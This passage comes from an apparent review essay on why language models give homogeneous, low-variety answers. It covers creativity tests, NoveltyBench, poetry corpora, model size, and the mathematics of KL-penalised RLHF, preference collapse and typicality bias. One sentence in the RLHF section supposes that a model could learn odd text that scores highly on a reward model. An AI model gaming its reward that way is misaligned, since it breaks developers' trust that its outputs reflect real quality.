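The newer models' shares add up to more than 100% when the other metaphors are included, because some answers gave more than one. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. The original description was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more alike, since nearly all of them give the same answer.

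Time may be an unusually easy topic to agree on. It drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, silence and food. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small test with crowd workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

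### Creativity tests with models and people

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on three standard psychological tests. In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they are given a starting word and produce a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

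Wenger and Kenett's preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports results for 102 people and seven models, each from a different company. They scored originality by how far each answer was from the prompt in meaning or, when the task was to list ten nouns, by how far apart the nouns were. They measured variety as the average distance between different respondents' answers.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
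|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A typical model is about as original as a typical person, but models as a group give much less varied answers than people do. Both can be true because a far-fetched use for a fork still counts as original even if every model gives it. Answer length cannot explain the gap on the ten-noun test, where people and models all give the same number of words, although that gap is the smallest of the three tests. Some of the crowd workers could have used a chatbot, but that would probably have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller. Answers that people gave in person before chatbots became common were about as varied as the crowd workers' answers.

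Wenger and Kenett also changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. With "You are a helpful assistant," variety on the alternative uses test was 0.46, compared with 0.74 for humans. Demanding novel, bold answers and promising $200 for the highest score raised it to 0.58. This closes about two fifths of the gap, though Wenger and Kenett describe the improvement as slight. Asking for bland, unoriginal answers also raised variety, to 0.49, so some of the improvement may come simply from changing the usual prompt.

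### Habits that set models apart

Different models' answers can be alike in content but differ in how they are written. Qiu and colleagues gave 18 models 279 requests from Infinity-Chat and compared their answers on 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. The table shows the average distance between answers on five of these measures. Each random pair consists of two answers drawn from any model and any request.

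| Measure | One model twice | Two models | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Use of headings | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Stock openings | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Stock closings | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Answers from two different models are nearly as close in meaning as two answers from the same model, but their openings and closings differ almost as much as those of randomly paired answers. Part of this contrast comes from the comparison itself, because randomly paired answers usually concern different topics and so differ in meaning. Even so, openings are nearly five times as far apart between two models as within one, while overall meanings are less than twice as far apart.

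*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier trained on the text of several models could identify with high accuracy which model had written a passage. On chat models, it did better than chance even when it saw only the first few tokens, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that openings are among the most distinctive features. Names such as Elias in Gemini's stories and Mara in GPT's are probably distinctive in the same way.

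Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternative uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat requests. The larger drop may not reflect more similar ideas, because the team turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, that alone could move their embeddings closer together.

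Qiu and colleagues looked for the same trend in five families of open-weight models, using one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by almost 10% and the difference in closings more than doubled. Individual models also repeated themselves more over the same period, by most measures. The newer models' answers seem to be more alike in their general subject but less alike in their details, although these models also differed from the older ones in size and design.

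### Why different companies' models might converge

Different companies' models could give similar answers because they were trained on the same web pages, because some were trained on other models' output, or because their developers used similar preference data and methods. Patel and colleagues note that their data cannot separate these causes, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question open.

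Wenger suspected from the start that commercial models were likely to have limited variety because they all train on roughly the whole internet with the same goal, as she explains in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*. The most direct support comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, in which Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that prompting alone could make base models converge much as chat models do. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning could reveal or amplify convergence but not introduce it. This suggests that the convergence comes from pre-training, though not necessarily from the shared text, since base models also share the objective of predicting the next token.

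Shared web data easily explains why models default to the river, an old and common metaphor. It is a weaker explanation for lighthouse keepers called Elias, who are rare both in human fiction and in Olmo 3's pre-training data.

If shared text were the main cause, models from the same company should also be especially alike, because they probably share the most training data. In Wenger and Kenett's preprint, five of Meta's Llama models were no more alike, on average, than models from different companies. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the published version found greater similarity within a company, so the published result may be less clear-cut.

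Training on other models' output could spread a default answer even if it is rare on the web. Developers do train this way, as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data shows. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models had unusually high similarities even with models outside their own families. This could be because many developers trained on GPT's or Qwen's answers, but it could also be because GPT and Qwen models give the most typical answer to each request. A better test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on answers from different companies' models, then check whether each copy picks up the defaults of the model it learned from.

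Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another Allen Institute project, which starts from one of Meta's base models. The embedding distance between the two was 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 0.17 after DPO, the preference-training stage, and barely changed after RLVR. Preference training can therefore bring models with different starting points closer together. It is harder to say how much it does this between companies, because one institute designed both projects and may have used similar preference data.

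Jiang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism for this similarity. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. When people considered the answers about equally good, the reward models' scores followed the human ratings less closely. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally. But correlations tend to fall whenever the items differ less in quality, which could account for some of the drop. The result also doesn't show that different reward models favour the same answer, which they would have to do to make different companies' models converge.

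### When people write with AI

Similar suggestions can make people's work more alike. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, stories people wrote with help from GPT-4 were more creative than those people wrote alone but resembled each other more, according to Duke University. Giving the writers different chatbots might have helped a little, but Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that it would not have restored the variety of people working alone. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who worked with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. That increase is smaller than the large gap between models and people on the creativity tests, probably because people restore some of the lost variety when they choose among a chatbot's suggestions and rewrite them.

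## Model size and the gap between what models can write and what they do write

The evidence is mixed on whether larger language models, which store more words and facts than smaller ones, give more varied answers. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so a 7B model has 7 billion of them. Results differ partly because studies measure two different things, range and evenness. Range is the number of different answers a model gives over a very large number of requests, and evenness is how equally it spreads its answers over that range.

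Two invented models show how far range and evenness can come apart. Model A tells the same story 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among 1,000 stories. Model B knows only 20 stories but tells each equally often. If a model tells story i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different stories in n requests is:

E[different stories] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

| Requests | Different stories from A | Different stories from B |
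|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1,001 | 20 |

A is far more repetitive in a sample of ten stories, even though it has fifty times the range in a sample of 100,000.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, examined both the range and evenness of about 1.13 million English poems. They combined each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 subjects, all taken from a Poetry Foundation collection. Nineteen open-weight models each wrote a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would shape the results. Sixteen of these models, with 3B to 32B parameters, then answered all the prompts, producing about 70,000 poems each.

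To measure range, the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhymes between words at the ends of lines. Even when they counted only rhymes at most two lines apart, every model rhymed thousands of different words, from 3,794 for Qwen3 4B to 6,929 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models produced between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct rhyming pairs. Both counts rose with model size, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.77. The counts are not adjusted for poem length, which could explain some of the increase, because longer poems have more line endings to rhyme.

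Size had a weaker relationship with the share of a model's vocabulary that it ever rhymed. The correlation was about 0.47, short of the 0.50 needed for statistical significance with only sixteen models, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. This share also doesn't measure evenness, since a word rhymed once counts as much as one rhymed in every poem.

The share of the poetry that comes from the most common words is a better guide to evenness. Matthews and Hamilton counted each word or rhyming pair once per poem, then calculated what share of all occurrences came from the most frequent 1%.

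| Most frequent 1% of | Share in models' poems | Share in human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46.3–61.5% | 24.9% |
| Rhyming pairs | 30.7–49.8% | 11.9% |

The human figures come from 1,442 poems, about a fiftieth as many as each model wrote. A larger collection contains more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary includes more words and covers more of the text. The human poems also have a different mix of forms and subjects, and they come from many published poets, whom editors may have chosen partly for their originality. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model, with the same mix of forms and subjects, would make the comparison fairer and would probably shrink the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

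A model can also spread its choices relatively evenly in one respect and not in another. Gemma 3 4B had the most concentrated rhymes of the sixteen models but tied for the least concentrated vocabulary.

To compare individual poems, Matthews and Hamilton used Jaccard similarity, the number of content words two poems share divided by the number of different content words in both together:

J(i, j) = |Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ| / |Wᵢ ∪ Wⱼ|

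Here Wᵢ is the set of content words in poem i, excluding words such as "the" and "in." For example, an OLMo haiku about incarceration opens with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama haiku with "Cold steel walls confine." OLMo's poem has 12 content words and Llama's has 10, and they share three: "cold," "walls" and "confine." Together they contain 19 different words, so their similarity is 3/19, or 0.16. That is also the average for two haiku on the same subject by the same model. Couplets were the least alike, averaging 0.08.

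Jaccard similarity was almost the same for the two OLMo models, at 0.097 for the 7B model and 0.096 for the 32B model. In the Qwen3 family, the two smallest models gave the most repetitive answers. Like other word-based measures, though, Jaccard similarity doesn't detect the same idea repeated in different words.

Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral 3 3B used it in 65%. The word is fairly common in poetry, and the study doesn't include a rate for human poets. Other words and phrases were common in only one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush." Models also added unrequested titles, and seven of the ten most common titles began with "The Weight of."

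Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models are "lazy," meaning that they have a large poetic vocabulary but rely on a small part of it. The rhyme counts support this, since even the smallest models rhymed thousands of real words. The rarest words are weaker evidence of ability because some are French and others are glitches, such as "unwavsystem," where OLMo seems to have produced "system" in place of an apostrophe. The researchers ran each model with its own default sampling settings, which could explain some of the differences between model families.

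### NoveltyBench

Few users will ever see 70,000 poems from a model. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 chat models, at a temperature of 1. The researchers, a different team from the one that wrote *Verbalized Sampling*, wrote 100 of the prompts and took the rest from WildChat.

The benchmark puts two answers in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched their labels on 79% of the other 100, although an appendix gives 71%. A program then compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The score is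 the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

The eight researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The researchers all belonged to one institution, so they consider their variety a rough lower bound for people in general. But they knew the prompts were meant to produce varied answers, which may have encouraged unusual ones. One person asked about cars eight times would probably repeat the same answer too.

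The models came much closer to human variety when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. As with the poems, the models could give other answers but rarely did by default.

Within a family, larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers. The table shows the two families for which every model's size is public. The last column shows utility, which also takes quality into account.

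| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The pattern has exceptions. Llama's 405B model gave more distinct answers than its 70B model, and GPT-4o gave slightly more (3.88) than the smaller GPT-4o mini (3.65).

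Utility assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the team set at 0.8. A reward model rates the quality uᵢ of each answer from 1 to 10, and repeats earn nothing:

Utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ, summed over answers that start a new group

A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8, scores 1.8, while one that gives ten distinct answers with a quality of 4 scores 4. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of any model but the lowest utility in its family. Much of its variety therefore came from poor answers. But Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models.

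NoveltyBench's leaderboard lists the same 20 models, all dated 27 March 2025. The benchmark score table in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) also has no NoveltyBench result for Claude 4.5 or Gemini 2.5. The finding about size therefore comes from models that are now old.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, reused the benchmark's prompts with 18 open models from four families, but asked each model to list as many answers as it could. Smaller models again gave more distinct answers, while larger ones gave better answers. On a combined score, the total quality of a model's distinct answers, medium-sized models such as Llama 8B and Qwen 14B did best on the handwritten prompts. OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, did best on the WildChat prompts.

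### Variety and quality

Small models can seem varied just because they make more mistakes. Davey and colleagues found that the smallest models in their multilingual study, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, often produced incoherent text outside English, which made their answers less similar without adding any ideas.

But mistakes don't explain every case. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) asked Llama models for molecules with particular properties. On a score that counts only unique, new molecules that meet the requirements, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.394 and the 70B version 0.126. The larger model met the requirements more often but kept producing the same molecules.

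*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable result for large models. The study compared 7B or 8B Llama models with 70B ones on 100 story prompts from Reddit, using a language model to judge the answers. The larger models' stories were slightly less varied, by 0.20 standard deviations. When the score also included quality, the larger models scored 0.53 standard deviations higher.

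A higher score doesn't show that larger models repeat themselves less, because the score multiplies the distance between two stories by the quality of each. For example, if two models' stories are equally far apart, at 0.5, but one model's stories have a quality of 0.6 and the other's 0.8, the scores are 0.18 and 0.32. The second model scores higher although its stories are no more varied. The score is still a sensible measure for someone who wants several good stories.

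### Comparisons that change little except size

Most of these studies compare models that differ in more than size. The Llama models in NoveltyBench come from three releases, and the 70B model, which gave the fewest distinct answers, is from the latest, Llama 3.3. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found the same order on a very different task. They asked models to write out the probability that a traveller from Indianapolis would choose each of 300 airports. Over 20 attempts, Llama's 8B model named 100 destinations, the 70B model 32 and the 405B model 54. Their 70B model was also Llama 3.3, so its low counts in both studies could come from how Meta trained that release rather than from its size.

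Shypula and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by pairing small and large models from the same family with the same kind of post-training. The small drop in variety they found is therefore better evidence about size than the much larger drops in NoveltyBench, although it comes from only two generations of Llama.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared base and chat versions of models at several sizes. Sui gave each model the beginning of a *New Yorker* story and used the model's probabilities to measure how surprising the author's next sentence was compared with the model's own continuation. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising, on a logarithmic scale.

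| Model | Base version | Chat version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

The base OLMo 2 models are about equally predictable at every size, but post-training adds much less predictability to the larger ones. Sui also describes a steady decline in Gemma 3, though the figures level off after 12B. These results may not contradict NoveltyBench, where larger models usually gave a narrower range of answers, because Sui measured how predictable the next sentence is in the middle of a particular story. A model could write unpredictable sentences and still produce the same plot whenever someone asks for a story.

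These studies suggest that larger models can write a wider range of answers but don't reliably spread their answers more evenly across that range. In *Verbalized Sampling*, larger models gained more from prompts that asked for several answers with a probability for each, which fits this pattern. The best-controlled comparisons give little reason to think that size itself causes a severe collapse.

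Base models offer a cleaner test of the effect of size because they have had no post-training. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the same data in the same order at every size. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the text Pythia generated was less varied than its training data, and the gap remained substantial at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

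Post-training can affect the variety of a model's answers much more than size does. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), 97% of a 3B chat model's answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group of similar answers, compared with 38% for the 3B base model. The figure was 100% for a 7B chat model from the same family, though it was tested on only 20 prompts.

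## Why the training objective favours a few answers

The goal that developers set for preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can itself favour a narrow set of answers. When it does, a model would repeat itself even if its training worked perfectly. Training faults, such as careless rating or a flawed reward model, can also reduce variety.

### The objective and its optimum

If RLHF optimised only for the reward model's scores, the language model could learn to produce odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore penalise it for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the model saved at the end of supervised fine-tuning.

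For a single prompt, let R(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) the answer's probability under the reference model. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

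KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence, so a low β lets training increase the reward even if the distributions move further apart.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what the model would look like if training reached the highest possible value of J. To find out, put both terms under one sum:

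J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the divergence from π* is zero, which happens when the model is π* itself. Earlier researchers already knew the formula for π*. DPO is based on it, so it also applies to preference optimisation without a separate reward model.

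To compare two answers, a and b, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, leaving

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

### Small differences in reward

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, but one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the better answer about 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is about 10⁴³, so in practice the second answer would never appear.

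The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the ideal model unchanged. A β of 0.01 is therefore low only if the rewards of good answers typically differ by much more than 0.01.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but under its much stricter definition, collapse happens only if an answer that is possible under the reference model drops to a probability of zero. An answer can still have a probability as low as 10⁻⁴³, so the guarantee doesn't help a user who asks for ten stories.

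Exponential gaps also turn slight majorities into large ones. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If 51% of raters prefer an answer that suggests coffee and 49% prefer one that suggests tea, the difference in reward is log(51/49), or about 0.04. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split to show that a model trained with no penalty would always give the majority's answer. The next table shows how often the ideal model would suggest coffee with the penalty.

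| β | Reference model suggests each equally often | Reference model suggests tea 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only in the first cell, where β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. A lower β exaggerates the majority's preference, while a higher β passes on the reference model's biases, even when most raters disagree with them. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. The problem remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

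They also looked for signs of preference collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided.

This is weak evidence that the models ignore minority views. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a short answer can be far more probable than a long one simply because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. A model can also express the same opinion in thousands of ways, each very improbable. To find out how often it expresses that opinion, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all those texts or collect many samples.

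### Equal rewards

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the formula becomes

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)

RLVR usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose a maths problem has two valid solutions. The reference model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 20%. With a low β, the wrong answers almost disappear, leaving the two solutions at about 75% and 25%. The first is still three times as common as the second, whatever the value of β.

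The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is stronger than this result supports. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves any imbalance in the reference model but doesn't increase it. If the reference model spread its answers evenly over a hundred good stories, so would the ideal model.

A rarer answer can overtake a common one only if it earns more reward. The two become equally likely when

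R(b) − R(a) = β × [log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b)]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1 but a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained model's most likely output did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

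Both outputs are common only near that point. According to the formula, the first is 1.3 times as likely as the second at β = 0.15, but the second is 22 times as likely as the first at β = 0.05. Adjusting β therefore mostly changes which output is more common. GX-Chen and colleagues use the condition for equal probabilities to design a remedy that rescales the rewards.

### Changing the penalty

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering," so one might expect forward KL to protect variety better.

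That description comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated one. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two humps, minimising reverse KL places it over one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both humps, so whether it does depends on which distribution maximises the whole objective, including the reward.

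With a forward-KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that this distribution is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator so, as before, they keep the ratio they had under the reference model.

Unequal rewards still favour the better answer, but much less sharply. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward, the formulas give these ratios:

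| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | 200 |

Forward KL therefore makes the collapse less severe at a low β but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.01, the better answer still has a probability of 95%. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a broader family of penalties, because any penalty that compares the model with a biased reference can pass that bias on to the model.

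*Beyond Mode Collapse* nevertheless attributes the problem to reverse KL and proposes a method based on forward KL. The method builds a new target distribution from a group of the model's own attempts and trains the model to match it, rather than simply reversing the penalty. The two papers therefore disagree less than it seems, because changing the target can preserve variety even when changing the penalty does not.

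### How training can pick a winner

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. It earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with many values of β and different random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured before training.

The formula for the optimum doesn't fully explain this. Both numbers earned the same reward, so a model trained to the optimum would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs favoured one number more strongly than the optimum would. The runs that settled on 2 reversed the model's original preference for 1.

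A possible explanation comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that maximising the average reward causes collapse through the way the model learns, without any KL penalty. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, then

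d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability. When two answers are equally good, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

The maths problem shows how far this can go. The model starts with two correct solutions at 60% and 20%, and wrong answers at 20%. Its average reward is 0.8, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.2. The update is 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Following the equation onwards, and treating all the wrong answers as one, gives these results:

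| Wrong answers remaining | First solution's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 75% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the share at 75%. The collapse is slow because the advantages shrink as the wrong answers disappear. Each row takes roughly ten times as long to reach as the one before. If every answer earns the same reward from the start, the advantages are all zero and nothing changes. So the feedback loop needs some worse answers to get started, although Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't depend on unequal rewards.

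They also say that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties or bonuses for randomness, as long as the objective is still the average reward. But adding either one changes the objective. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between equally good answers, and with only a bonus for randomness, it makes them equally likely. The claim that collapse is inevitable therefore holds only when nothing counteracts the feedback loop.

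In practice, the opposing force can be too weak. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid with several equally rewarding regions, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others from the same group. Despite a bonus for randomness, the agent went mostly to one region. Chance probably helps determine which option becomes dominant in such experiments. Once a model stops producing an answer, training has no new examples of it to reward.

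The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also suggests that how models learn may contribute to mode collapse. It proposes an update rule that limits the total reinforcement any action can receive, so that a model isn't repeatedly pushed towards an action just because it happened to try that action often.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, argue that differences in reward partly reflect familiarity as well as quality. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

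They use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, since a base model learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text. They then write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

R_true is the answer's real quality, and α measures the strength of the bias. The full version also includes a noise term, which cancels because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here π_ref is the base model, so the same probability appears both in the reward and in the KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

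π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so among them the ideal model raises each of the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales the results. If there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the proportions stay the same. Typicality bias raises γ above 1, which shifts probability towards the most typical answer.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which sum to 0.16. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the raters' bias has raised the most likely joke's probability from 0.5 to about 0.78.

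Sharpening by γ has the same mathematical form as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but it applies to whole answers rather than to one token at a time. It is also part of the trained model, so it remains when the user samples at a temperature of 1.

If raters scored equally good answers equally, the ideal model would be no narrower than its reference model. But a small, consistent preference for familiar answers is enough to make it narrower, and collecting more ratings doesn't help if all the raters share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a perfectly estimated reward.

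### Testing for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness score, and calculated how probable each answer was under two base models. They then checked whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

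| Base model | Pairs | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 |

Both estimates from the matched pairs have a standard error of 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is moderate. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score, compared with 50% if typicality made no difference.

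The main weakness is that equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness. Base models may assign a higher probability to the better answer because it resembles careful writing. Raters who reward clarity would then appear to reward familiarity. The regression also doesn't control for length, which can affect both the average probability of a token and how helpful an answer seems.

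In a second test, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, always above the 50% expected by chance. But this test has the same problem. It doesn't hold quality constant at all, so the preferred answers may be more probable because they are better. One of the datasets contains judgments from GPT-4 instead of people, so human psychology can't be the direct cause there, although GPT-4 may have learned the preference from human raters.

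HelpSteer also isn't the best dataset for studying stories and jokes, because correctness matters much less in fiction and raters might value surprise more in a joke than in an explanation. A more direct test would give people pairs of jokes that readers had already separately rated as equally funny, then see whether they chose the more familiar one.

There is also a mismatch between the estimate and the theory. In the theory, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. In the HelpSteer test, it multiplies the average per token. For an answer of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.57/n in the theory. If competing answers have the same length, γ becomes 1 + 0.57/(nβ):

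| Length of answer | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 | γ at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
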